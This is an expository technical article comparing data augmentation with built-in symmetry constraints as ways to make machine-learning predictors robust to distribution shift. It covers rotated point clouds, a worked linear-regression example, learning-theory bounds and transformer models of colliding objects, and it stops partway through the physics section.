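# Data augmentation and architectural constraint as routes to generalisation under distribution shift

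## Two ways to prepare a predictor for inputs it has not seen

In machine learning, a predictor is a function, fitted to data, that maps an input to an output such as a label, a force or a count. A predictor that does well on its test set often does worse in use, because the inputs differ from those in its training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Two remedies are common when people know at least roughly what the difference will be. Data augmentation adds training examples that a program makes from existing ones or from a simulator, with labels that are known or can be computed. Architectural constraint builds a rule into the model, so that the model obeys the rule whatever the values of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

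### Upright objects, then turned ones

3D shape recognition is a simple example. A point cloud is a set of points on the surface of an object, such as a laser scanner produces. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) trained ten networks to sort clouds of 1,024 points into ten classes. A program rotated each training shape by up to about 80 degrees either way around the vertical axis and by less around the other two, so the shapes stayed roughly upright. DGCNN, a widely used network, correctly classified 93.7% of 300 test shapes in their standard pose, but only 65.3% when the same shapes were turned by 120 degrees around the vertical axis. PointNet, an older and simpler network, fell from 89.0% to 61.0%.

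A network called RIConv scored 90.3% on both sets. It uses distances and angles measured against small reference axes on the shape, rather than the coordinates of the points. Turning the shape doesn't change these distances and angles.

The size of the drop depends on the network and its training data. PointMLP, another of the ten, lost only six points, while *Tensor field networks* (2018) reports that PointNet does little better than guessing on randomly rotated shapes if its training included no rotation. For ordinary images, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) measured drops of 14.5% to 45.5% across a collection of networks, with smaller drops for networks trained on larger datasets. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave five large image networks a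 choice of two labels for each picture. Four of them made no mistakes on upright objects, but the best of the five reached only 70.1% on rotated ones, where guessing gives 50%. The test was somewhat biased against networks, because a different network had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures. Even so, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model, scored 97.7%, close to the 98.9% that people scored.

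Newer models still have this problem. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, tested five current models that work out camera positions and 3D structure from a set of photos. Turning three photos in a set of twelve sideways lowered accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.03 for the most robust model and by 0.36 for Depth Anything 3, which had scored 0.88. Depth Anything 3's confidence was only a weak sign of rotation. It was lower for a rotated photo than for an upright one from the same set in 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

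### Why a low training error promises so little

Some notation helps here, mostly that of Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*. Write $f_\theta$ for the predictor with weights $\theta$. The set of all functions that the model can represent, one for each setting of the weights, is its hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. The training distribution $\mathfrak{D}$ is the source of the training pairs $(x, y)$ of input and correct output, and a loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The quantity of interest is the risk, the expected loss over $\mathfrak{D}$. Since nobody has $\mathfrak{D}$ itself, training minimises the average over $n$ examples instead:

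$$\hat{R}(f_\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

If this average stays low on fresh examples from $\mathfrak{D}$, the risk under $\mathfrak{D}$ is probably low too. The test distribution, $\mathfrak{D}'$, is the one on which the predictor is used. Under distribution shift, $\mathfrak{D}'$ differs from $\mathfrak{D}$, either in the inputs or in how outputs depend on them, and a low average on examples from $\mathfrak{D}$ no longer implies that the risk under $\mathfrak{D}'$ is probably low. A flexible hypothesis class contains many functions that agree on every upright chair and disagree on chairs turned by 120 degrees. These functions all have the same training error and the same risk under $\mathfrak{D}$, so more upright chairs cannot distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on details of the network and the optimiser that have nothing to do with turned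 chairs.

The training data can also favour the wrong function. *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a photographer who tends to go out on sunny mornings or snowy evenings, and so photographs dogs mostly on grass and cats mostly in snow. A predictor that uses the background to tell the animals apart will have low error on those photos but fail on a dog in snow.

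A test set with the same biases as the training set does not measure how well a predictor handles unfamiliar inputs. In ImageNet3D, a standard dataset for estimating object orientation, the viewpoints cluster around the usual camera height. *Every9D-22M* (2026) reports that models trained on a broader range of viewpoints do considerably worse on ImageNet3D, which favours models with a built-in bias towards the viewpoints of ordinary photographs.

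### More examples, or fewer functions

Augmentation changes the sum that training minimises. Choose a set $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations that ought to leave the label alone, and a probability distribution $\mathfrak{G}$ over them. Then average the loss over transformed copies of each example:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathfrak{G}}\big[\ell(f(g x_i), y_i)\big]$$

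In practice, the program draws a random transformation each time it uses an example, which approximates the average over many passes. If the correct output changes with the input, as the direction of a force does when the whole scene rotates, the program transforms $y_i$ too. Hounie and colleagues describe the effect as replacing each isolated training point with a small cloud of points around it. If the cloud does not resemble the real distribution, the new sum is a worse estimate of the risk than the old one.

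Constraint leaves the sum alone and changes the set of functions over which training searches:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}_C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad \mathcal{H}_C \subset \mathcal{H}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_C$ contains only functions that satisfy the rule. Augmentation keeps all of $\mathcal{H}$ but raises the training loss of functions that fail on turned chairs, whereas constraint removes those functions. A constrained network therefore satisfies its rule even with random weights, before training has made its predictions useful.

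### Groups, orbits and convolution

The best understood rules are symmetries. A set of transformations forms a group if it includes the transformation that does nothing, the reverse of each of its members, and the result of performing any two in a row. *Discrete Rotation Equivariance for Point Cloud Recognition* (2019) uses small groups such as the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The orbit of an input is the set of versions of it that the group produces. Under those rotations, a chair's orbit has four members, while the orbit of a plain cone standing on its base effectively has one. Chowdhury and colleagues left cones, bottles and vases out of their tests because turning them about the vertical changes almost nothing.

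A function is invariant if its output stays the same when the input is transformed:

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the group}$$

An invariant function is constant on each orbit, so training that fixes its output for one member of an orbit fixes it for all of them. A function is equivariant if its output transforms along with its input, $f(gx) = g f(x)$, where $g$ on the right acts on outputs. When the objects in a photo move sideways, the photo's label should stay the same (invariance), while a map of where the objects are should shift with them (equivariance).

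Convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, is equivariant to sideways and vertical shifts. It slides one small filter $w$ over the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position $u$:

$$(w * x)(u) = \sum_v w(v)\, x(u+v)$$

If the image shifts by $a$, the value at $u$ becomes $x(u-a)$ and the sum becomes $\sum_v w(v)\,x(u+v-a)$, which is the old result at position $u-a$. The output therefore also shifts by $a$. Except at the edges of the image, this holds whatever the values of $w$, so it covers every filter that training could produce. Averaging the output over all positions then gives an invariant result. However, the guarantee covers only shifts of the image. Kumar (2025), in *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*, points out that ordinary convolutions are not equivariant to movement in depth, but detectors still use them to estimate how far away a car is.

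A network can be made invariant to rotation at its first step or its last. RIConv discards orientation at the start. Equivariant networks keep it through their layers and, as *An intuitive multi-frequency feature representation for SO(3)-equivariant networks* (2024) describes, add an invariant layer at the end if the task is to name the object. Discarding orientation early can lose information needed to tell shapes apart. *Tensor field networks* used eight small block shapes that no network working from distances or angles alone can fully tell apart. Its equivariant network classified all eight perfectly after training on a single orientation of each.

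### Rules other than symmetry

Much of what people know about a problem does not take the form of a group, and there are other ways to shrink a hypothesis class. The main kinds of constraint are these:

- Symmetry: the function is invariant or equivariant under a stated group.
- Restricted inputs: the function has the form $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ drops or rescales the quantities whose range is going to change. Whatever $\phi$ removes cannot affect the output.
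- Monotonicity: if $x \le x'$ then $f(x) \le f(x')$. The number of products under 200 euros in a shop's database cannot be smaller than the number under 100.
- Bounded sensitivity: $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$. The smallest $L$ that works is the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit change of the input.
- Restricted computation: the model must reach its answer through steps of a fixed form, for instance by applying one operation over and over along a sequence, so that a longer input needs more steps but no new kind of step.

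Augmentation places fewer requirements on the structure of the transformations. Hounie and colleagues note that the usual image augmentations do not form a group. Cutout, for example, blanks a square of the image, and no transformation can restore it.

### Methods in between

Several methods combine the two routes. One is a soft penalty, a term added to the training loss that discourages the network from breaking the rule but does not prevent it. Chowdhury and colleagues penalised the angle between a network's internal summary of a shape and its summary of the same shape after rotation, noise or partial occlusion, with the rotations drawn from all possible orientations. DGCNN's accuracy at 120 degrees rose only from 65.3% to 69.7%. A heavier penalty risks leading the network to give every shape the same summary, which satisfies the penalty perfectly. At four times the usual weight, PointNet++'s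 accuracy on upright shapes fell to 47.3%, though two other networks trained normally.

The weight of a penalty is a guess, and Hounie and colleagues replace it with a limit. Their method minimises the loss on the original examples, subject to a cap $\epsilon$ on the average loss over the worst transformed copies:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \ell(f_\theta(gx), y)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

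Finding the exact transformation that maximises a deep network's loss is too hard, so the algorithm samples transformations that tend to give high loss. At each step it proposes a random transformation and accepts it in place of the current one if the new loss is higher. Otherwise, it accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new loss to the old. Two such steps per example were enough in the main experiments. A multiplier $\gamma$ sets the weight of the transformed copies in training. After each batch, $\gamma$ rises if their loss is above $\epsilon$ and falls, but never below zero, if their loss is below $\epsilon$. For a fixed $\gamma$, this is equivalent to ordinary augmentation that leaves a share $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the examples unchanged. The amount of augmentation therefore adjusts during training, and fades out if the model meets the limit without it.

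On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, one network reached 81.2% accuracy with the method and 79.9% with TrivialAugment, which draws its transformations uniformly. On photos of house numbers, the method did very slightly worse. Training also converges more slowly, and with strict limits it had not finished after the standard 200 passes through the data. The method is a form of augmentation, despite the word "constraint" in the title, because it caps an average over the data without restricting the hypothesis class or guaranteeing anything about individual inputs. The benchmarks contain no deliberate distribution shift, so the gains are evidence about ordinary accuracy.

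Test-time averaging can be applied to a network that is already trained. It runs the network on every member of the input's orbit and averages the outputs. For a finite group, the result is exactly invariant because transforming the input only reorders the terms of the average. However, averaging over four rotations requires running the network four times.

Canonicalisation turns each input to a standard pose before the model processes it. For photos, Shi and Gong tried two classifiers that predict which way is up. These righted 95% to 100% of the rotated photos but wrongly turned 3% to 5% of the upright ones. Those errors lowered the accuracy of all five 3D models on sets that needed no correction. For point clouds, Chowdhury and colleagues aligned each shape using its directions of greatest spread. This made DGCNN's accuracy nearly constant across angles at about 70%, compared with 94%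 for upright shapes without the alignment. Retraining the network on aligned shapes, which they did not try, would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

The two methods can also be combined. The network in *E2PN* (2022) is exactly equivariant to the finite group of rotational symmetries of an icosahedron and relies on augmentation for the rotations in between.

### What to ask of either route

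Comparing the two approaches requires specifying which shift each one covers. RIConv is unaffected by rotation but unusually sensitive to noise. Under strong random jitter of the points, its accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 84.7% for DGCNN. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect the cause is RIConv's reference axes, which jitter disturbs. After training with the soft penalty and noisy copies, RIConv reached 82.3% under the same jitter. A constraint that handles one shift can therefore be combined with extra examples that address another.

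Chowdhury and colleagues widened the rotations in the training data to the full circle around all three axes. The standard networks became about equally accurate at every angle, but with the same training budget, DGCNN's accuracy on upright shapes fell from 95.0% to 84.7%. PointMLP had the smallest drop, and ended on average 3.7 points behind RIConv++, a successor to RIConv. Results from a single budget cannot show whether more training would close such a gap, so researchers look at the scaling exponent, the power $\alpha$ in a rule of the form error $\propto N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the amount of data, parameters or computation. With a larger exponent, error falls faster as $N$ grows.

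The choice of route does not determine a model's size or how much computation each prediction takes. RIConv has 0.74 million parameters and DGCNN has 1.83 million, but RISurConv, a related model with the same invariance as RIConv, has 10.82 million. Hounie and colleagues warn that convolutions over groups of rotations are practical only for small groups or coarse approximations.

It also matters whether a property has been proved or only measured. A guarantee is a property proved for all inputs in a stated set. The widened networks have no guarantee, only good results at 144 combinations of axis and angle. Even a proof applies only to the mathematical function, so the program that computes it still needs testing. Two equivariant networks gave exactly the same accuracy at all 144 combinations, as theory requires, while RIConv's varied between 89.3% and 92.7%. Some measures, such as certified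 accuracy, combine proof and measurement. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the answer.

Finally, the rule may be false, or true but unhelpful. A six turned upside down is a nine, so a network invariant to half turns cannot tell them apart however much data it gets. Augmentation with the same false rule gives the network contradictory labels, and collecting more digits does not help, because the program turns those over too. But with augmentation, an engineer can narrow the range of rotations without redesigning the network. Even a true rule can reduce accuracy if the shift never comes. *Discrete Rotation Equivariance for Point Cloud Recognition* warns that when the shapes in use all stand upright, random rotation in training discards a known orientation and makes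 classification worse.

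## Linear regression with a known symmetry

Linear regression is simple enough that one can calculate exactly what each route costs and how much error it leaves. Take ten inputs whose true output is their sum, observed with noise $\xi$ of variance 1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10} + \xi$$

The sum of the ten inputs stays the same if every input moves one place along and the last moves to the front. Repeating this move gives ten cyclic shifts, which form a group, and the true function is invariant under this group. Suppose there are 20 training examples and the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean zero. In training, the first input has variance 1 and the other nine have variance 0.01. In testing, all ten have variance 1.

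The excess test error is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the true sum. It excludes the noise, which is unpredictable. For scale, a predictor that always outputs zero has an excess test error of 10, the variance of the sum.

### Ten weights or one

Ordinary least squares picks the ten weights $\hat w$ that minimise the squared error on the training examples. Let $X$ be the table of training inputs, with 20 rows and 10 columns, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector of ten ones, which are the true weights. The error in the weights is then $\hat w - \mathbf{1} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \xi$. Because the test inputs are independent with variance 1, the excess test error is the sum of the squared errors in the weights. Averaging over the noise turns that sum into the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, and a standard formula for Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ gives its expected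 value:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w - \mathbf{1}\|^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma^{-1}}{n-d-1} = \frac{1 + 9 \times 100}{20-10-1} = \frac{901}{9} \approx 100.1$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of inputs. The fitted predictor is ten times worse than one that always predicts zero. Nearly all of the error comes from the nine quiet inputs, which vary too little for 20 examples to determine their weights well. On new examples from the training distribution, the same predictor has an excess error of only 10/9, or about 1.1, because the badly estimated weights multiply tiny numbers.

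For the constrained model, note that a linear function is invariant under the shifts only if its ten weights are equal. It therefore has the form $f(x) = a s$, where $s$ is the sum of the inputs and $a$ is the only parameter. In training $s$ has variance $1 + 9 \times 0.01 = 1.09$, and in testing it has variance 10. The same calculation with one input in place of ten gives

$$10 \times \frac{1}{1.09 \times (20-2)} = \frac{10}{19.62} \approx 0.51$$

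The shift also raises this model's error, which is 1/18 (about 0.056) on the training distribution, but only because the sums are larger in testing. The error is 5.1% of the variance of the true output on both distributions.

### The same answer from 200 rows

Augmentation reaches exactly the same predictor. Replace each training example $(x_i, y_i)$ with its ten cyclic shifts, all carrying the label $y_i$, and fit ordinary least squares with all ten weights free. Write $S$ for the matrix that shifts the inputs by one place. The least-squares weights $w$ solve the normal equations:

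$$\sum_{i=1}^{20}\sum_{k=0}^{9} (S^k x_i)(S^k x_i)^\top w = \sum_{i=1}^{20}\sum_{k=0}^{9} (S^k x_i)\, y_i$$

Try equal weights, $w = a\mathbf{1}$. Shifting does not change a sum, so $(S^k x_i)^\top \mathbf{1} = s_i$ for every $k$. Adding up the ten shifts of $x_i$ puts every input in every position once, so $\sum_k S^k x_i = s_i \mathbf{1}$. The left side becomes $a\sum_i s_i^2\,\mathbf{1}$ and the right side $\sum_i s_i y_i\,\mathbf{1}$, and they agree when

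$$a = \frac{\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This is the least-squares solution of the one-parameter model. No other weights solve the equations, because 20 Gaussian examples already span all ten dimensions, which makes the matrix on the left invertible.

The two routes differ only in how much computation they take. Augmentation fits 10 parameters to 200 rows, and the constrained model fits one parameter to 20 rows. Setting up the normal equations takes roughly 20,000 multiplications in the first case and 40 in the second. The proof assumes that augmentation includes all ten shifts of every example. If a program draws only a few shifts at random, the weights will be close to equal but not exactly equal.

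The third option, test-time averaging, gives a different predictor. Averaging the outputs of the original ten-weight fit over the ten shifts of a test input is equivalent to replacing each weight with the mean of all ten. Each of the nine poorly estimated weights affects that mean as much as the good one does.

| Method | Training rows | Parameters | Excess error, training distribution | Excess error, test distribution |
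|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 20 | 10 | 1.11 | 100.1 |
| Same, averaged over shifts at test time | 20 | 10 | 1.09 | 10.0 |
| Least squares on all shifts | 200 | 10 | 0.056 | 0.51 |
| One-parameter model | 20 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.51 |

### When the symmetry is false

Now suppose the first true weight is 2 and the others are still 1. The shifts no longer preserve the output, much as gravity breaks the rotational symmetry of a simulated world. The equivalence proof made no use of where the labels came from, so augmentation and constraint still give identical predictors, and both are now wrong. With unlimited training data, $a$ settles at the value that fits the training distribution best:

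$$a^* = \frac{2 \times 1 + 9 \times 0.01}{1.09} \approx 1.917$$

The first input dominates the training data, so its weight is nearly right and the other nine are nearly double what they should be. This adds $(2 - 1.917)^2 + 9\,(1 - 1.917)^2 \approx 7.6$ to the test error, which no amount of data removes.

With 20 examples, imposing the false rule still gives a much lower total error than ordinary least squares, about 8.1 against 100. But the error of ordinary least squares is $901/(n-11)$, which keeps falling as the number of examples $n$ grows, and it drops below that of the other two methods at 129 examples.

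Most of the 7.6 comes from combining a false rule with a distribution shift. If training had used the test distribution, $a$ would have settled at 1.1 and the lasting error would have been 0.9. Held-out examples from the training distribution would hardly reveal the problem, because on them the false rule adds only 0.08 to the error of 1 due to noise. A weaker but true rule, which shifts only the last nine inputs among themselves, does better. It leaves two parameters, and its error is 101/17, or about 5.9, with 20 examples and shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

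### How far the result generalises

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, showed that a true symmetry gives a strictly positive benefit. They split any predictor into its average over the group, which is invariant, and a remainder that averages to zero on every orbit. If the true function is invariant, the noise is independent of the inputs, and the group leaves the test distribution unchanged, then replacing the predictor with its average lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the remainder. This holds however the predictor was obtained, so it covers the drop from 100.1 to 10.0 in the table, even though the training distribution there is not invariant.

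For least squares they calculated the size of the benefit. Their formula assumes Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the same distribution in training and testing, and a group that acts by rotations, reflections or reorderings of the inputs. If $n > d+1$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected benefit is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1}$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of independent directions in weight space that the symmetry rules out. With ten inputs of equal variance and 20 examples, the shifts rule out nine directions and the benefit is 9/9 = 1. Error falls from 10/9 to 1/9. The comparison is between least squares and its averaged version, and fitting the one-parameter model from the start would halve the error again, to 1/18. The number of transformations does not enter the formula. All 3,628,800 reorderings of ten inputs rule out the same nine directions as the ten shifts,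 while flipping the sign of one input rules out a single direction.

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) proves a general form of the equivalence for a linear model with a strictly convex loss and a group that acts linearly on the inputs. Transforming the weights by a group element leaves the fully augmented loss unchanged, so any transformed minimiser is also a minimiser. Strict convexity allows only one minimiser, so it must be invariant. The augmented loss equals the ordinary loss for invariant functions, so this minimiser is also the constrained solution.

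For nonlinear models, Lyle and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes upper bounds on the error. These bounds add to the training error a penalty for how far the trained model has moved from a guess fixed before training. Averaging a model over the group can reduce this penalty but never increase it, whereas augmentation leaves it unchanged. The ranking assumes that the data distribution is invariant, so that turned chairs are already as common as upright ones. Even then, a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error.

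The bounds did track the errors in one experiment. Lyle and colleagues classified point clouds of household objects, where the order of the points in a file is irrelevant. A fully connected network, which is not built to ignore that order, had a training error of 0.002 and a test error of 0.65. PointNet, which ignores the order, had a training error of 0.24 and a test error of 0.245. The bound was 0.533 for PointNet and 1.75 for the fully connected network. The second bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

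### When augmentation is the wrong algorithm

A model may also be unable to represent the right answers on transformed inputs. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, studied this for binary classification, assuming that transformations never change the true label of a real input and that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. If some function in the hypothesis class is correct on all real inputs and their transformed versions, augmentation reduces the number of examples needed in the worst case, though not always to the minimum.

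Their counterexample shows that augmentation can fail to capture the full benefit of a symmetry. The inputs are the whole numbers from $-2d$ to $2d$, without zero, and the group swaps each number with its negative. Every function in the class assigns 1 to exactly $d$ of the positive numbers and 0 to everything else. Negative numbers always get 0, so a learner that checks the mirror image of a positive test input can infer that its label is 0 without any training data. A learner that has to choose one function from the class must assign 1 to $d$ positive numbers. Even with augmentation, it needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples to learn which numbers should not get 1 and bring its error below $\varepsilon$.

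The situation is worse if the class contains a function that is correct on all real inputs but none that is also correct on the transformed ones. A small model might be able to recognise every upright car but not upside-down ones as well. Augmentation can then need more examples than plain training. Shao and colleagues proved that an optimal algorithm has to know which examples are original, and augmentation discards that information. The false symmetry in the regression caused a different problem, because the copies had wrong labels.

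### Bounds for a shifted test distribution

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, made the shift itself part of the theorem. The learner knows a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations, and the test inputs are training inputs to which somebody has applied one of them. The transformations need not form a group, but they must leave the labels correct. Choosing the function with the lowest worst-case training error over $\mathcal{T}$ then gives a worst-case test error within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class, with high probability, after a number of examples proportional to

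$$\frac{\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $\operatorname{vc}$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. The class $\mathcal{H}\circ\mathcal{T}$ contains the functions that apply a transformation from $\mathcal{T}$ and then a predictor from $\mathcal{H}$. If the transformations are linear and the predictor begins with an unrestricted linear layer, this class is no richer than $\mathcal{H}$, and the worst-case guarantee requires no more examples than ordinary learning.

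Ordinary augmentation has this guarantee only if some function in the class makes no errors under any of the transformations. Otherwise, it minimises the average error over transformations, which can be low even when the error on one of them is high. Montasser and colleagues solve this problem for a finite collection of transformations by training repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the transformations with the highest error, and then combining the resulting predictors.

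The theorem's assumption about labels is restrictive. In the regression, multiplying the nine low-variance inputs by ten turns the training distribution into the test distribution, but it also changes the sum, and so the label. A theorem of this kind would cover a test set in which the third input had the large variance instead of the first, because a cyclic shift of the training inputs produces it. The constrained model also handles the rescaling because it is linear as well as invariant, so a value of $a$ learned on small sums also holds for large ones.

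For augmentation alone, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, bounded the expected gap between the error on the original distribution and the loss on augmented training data. With $m$ examples and $r$ random transformations, the bound is

$$R\left(\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathfrak{D}\,\|\,\mathfrak{D}_{\mathrm{aug}})} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\text{data};\text{weights})}{m}} + \text{average of}\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\text{transformations};\text{weights})}{r}}\right)$$

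The first term measures how far augmentation moves the data distribution. The other two use mutual information, $I$, to measure how strongly the trained weights depend on the particular examples and on the transformations drawn. The theorem assumes that the loss has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with scale $R$, both across augmented data and across the transformed copies of any one example. Every bounded loss satisfies this assumption, but squared error with Gaussian inputs does not.

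Wider transformations tend to reduce the dependence on individual examples but increase the first term, which fits the common experience that mild augmentation helps and extreme augmentation hurts. However, the bound can be very loose. If the regression used a bounded loss instead of squared error, its ten shifts would make the first term roughly $2R$ regardless of the number of examples, even though augmentation is harmless there. For a loss between 0 and 1, $R$ is 1/2, so the first term would be about 1 and the bound would be almost uninformative. The bound also applies to error on the original distribution, and the first term disappears if the test data follow the augmented distribution instead.

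### Why neural networks break the equivalence

Two steps of the proof fail for a neural network. First, the network's loss is not convex in its weights, so there can be many minimisers, and some may lack the symmetry. Second, a network can be constant on the training orbits and vary on others, whereas a linear function that is constant on the orbits of ten independent examples is constant on every orbit.

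Lyle and colleagues demonstrated the second problem. They trained networks on handwritten digits in all four quarter-turn orientations and measured how much the outputs varied when they turned a picture. As training went on, the variation fell on new digits but rose on pictures of clothing, so the networks had learned to ignore the orientation of digits but not orientation in general.

One repair is to train many networks from different random starting weights and average their outputs. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, cite earlier proofs that an infinite ensemble trained this way with full augmentation is exactly equivariant. The argument relies on the fact that, for suitable architectures, rotating a network's input has the same effect as making a matching change to its weights. If neither the distribution of starting weights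 nor the augmented data has a preferred orientation, training is as likely to produce any network as its rotated counterpart, so the biases of individual networks cancel in the average. A finite ensemble is only approximately equivariant, and it multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction by the number of members.

Huang and colleagues studied a substitute that needs less compute, stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights of a single network from several points near the end of training. Training uses random batches, so the weights keep jittering around a minimum, and part of the jitter breaks the symmetry. In the regression, gradient descent on randomly shifted examples would likewise hover around equal weights, and averaging its path would remove most of the unevenness. The theory for networks assumes a finite group, training that has nearly converged,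 and layers of unlimited width. Under these assumptions, averaging reduces the part of the loss due to broken symmetry by more than its general effect on the loss would explain. Experiments with seven models on five image datasets, and a test on molecules, showed the same effect in networks of ordinary size. The final predictor is one network and takes no more compute to run than before, but it is still only approximately equivariant.

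### Averaging at test time

Lyle and colleagues recommend test-time averaging even after training with augmentation, because averaging cannot raise the expected error when the loss is convex and the distribution is invariant.

For large groups, computing the full average is infeasible. A graph with 20 nodes has $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ numberings, all describing the same graph. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) proved in *Test-Time Symmetrization* that a random sample can replace the full average if its size grows with the logarithm of the group's size. This growth is needed because the same sample has to work for every possible model. The error is averaged over the starting versions of the input. To be 99% sure of removing at least half of the variation for every model, their formula requires about 1,300 numberings of the 20-node graph. For a single fixed model, four are enough for the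 same reduction on average, by elementary statistics.

They also proved that sampling many answers to one wording of a question cannot substitute for rewording it, since a model's answers to one wording do not determine its answers to another. In experiments on four language models, rewording the question gave higher accuracy than repeated sampling for the same number of runs, provided the model was sensitive to the wording.

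Removing the variation leaves the regression with an error of 10, so it does not correct every error from training. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that, in models of the forces between atoms, test-time averaging improved unconstrained networks only minimally at every size and did not change the scaling exponent.

### A test with the right and the wrong group

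In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) compared these methods on small neural networks, each with 1,185 parameters. The inputs are points in a flat ring, and the label alternates with the angle so that rotating a point by $1/n$ of a full turn never changes its label. The equivariant network averages its output over the $n$ rotations of the input that preserve the label. A wrong-group version uses angles 0.7 times as large, which do not preserve the labels. Adly tested training sets of up to 6,400 examples to find how many each method needed for at least three of five runs to reach 80% accuracy.

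| $n$ | Right group | No constraint | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | not reached |

Wherever the model constrained to the wrong group reached the target, it needed 4 to 16 times as many examples as the unconstrained model. This is a more severe form of the harm that a false symmetry caused in the regression, and it shows that not every constraint of the same size helps. It is less clear whether the penalty grows with $n$, because Adly's confidence interval for the difference in growth rate between the wrong group and no constraint includes zero.

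The size of the benefit from the right group is also uncertain. Theory for related models predicts that the training data needed falls by a factor proportional to $n$. The table shows a 16-fold reduction at $n = 12$, but a smaller replication with fresh random seeds found only a twofold one, and a run with more closely spaced training sizes was inconclusive. The equivariant network does not reduce computation, because it processes $n$ copies of every input.

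With one run per test input, Adly's augmented network failed to reach the target in nearly every case with $n \geq 3$. When its outputs were averaged over the rotations, it matched the equivariant network exactly. Both results follow from an unusual form of augmentation. Standard augmentation computes a loss for each copy and averages the losses, but Adly averaged the outputs first and computed one loss from the result, which is how the equivariant network trains.

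In the regression, the average output over ten shifts depends only on the sum of the weights, so the weights $(10, 0, \dots, 0)$ fit as well as $(1, \dots, 1)$. The two make identical predictions when outputs are averaged at test time, but without averaging the first predicts ten times the first input and ignores the rest. Lyle and colleagues saw the same dependence on averaging in image networks trained with averages over a few random rotations, whose loss on single pictures rose during training while the loss of the average fell. Adly's experiment is therefore good evidence about the harm caused by a wrong group, but it does not test augmentation as people ordinarily use it.

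## Moving objects seen from new angles

Simulated physics allows a larger test of ordinary augmentation, because a simulator can supply almost unlimited data and the laws of motion do not depend on which way a scene faces. Rotating a recording of two colliding blocks about the vertical axis therefore produces another correct recording.

### Colliding objects and two transformers

For *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) generated 400,000 short scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide above a floor. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangles, and an average scene contains about 5,500 triangles. The network receives the positions of all the triangles' corners at two successive moments and predicts their positions at the next. Collisions are the hardest part to predict because forces change almost instantly and objects rarely touch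 at the corners of their triangles.

They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer. Transformers treat the input as a set of items (here the triangles) and update each item using information from the others. The Geometric Algebra Transformer stores part of its internal information in blocks of 16 numbers that represent geometric objects and operations, such as points, planes and rotations, and it is equivariant to all rotations, shifts and reflections of space. Gravity would break that symmetry, so this network takes the direction of gravity as an input that turns with the scene. Both networks ignore the order of the triangles and move each object as a rigid whole, so even the "unconstrained" transformer has some rules built in.

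The first experiment fixed training computation at $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations and varied the amount of distinct data from 2 million to 200 billion triangles. Training went through the largest dataset once and repeated the smaller ones many times. Augmentation gave each scene a new random horizontal shift and rotation about the vertical axis on every pass. It left out tilts because the standard transformer has no input for the direction of gravity, so a tilted scene would have the wrong label.

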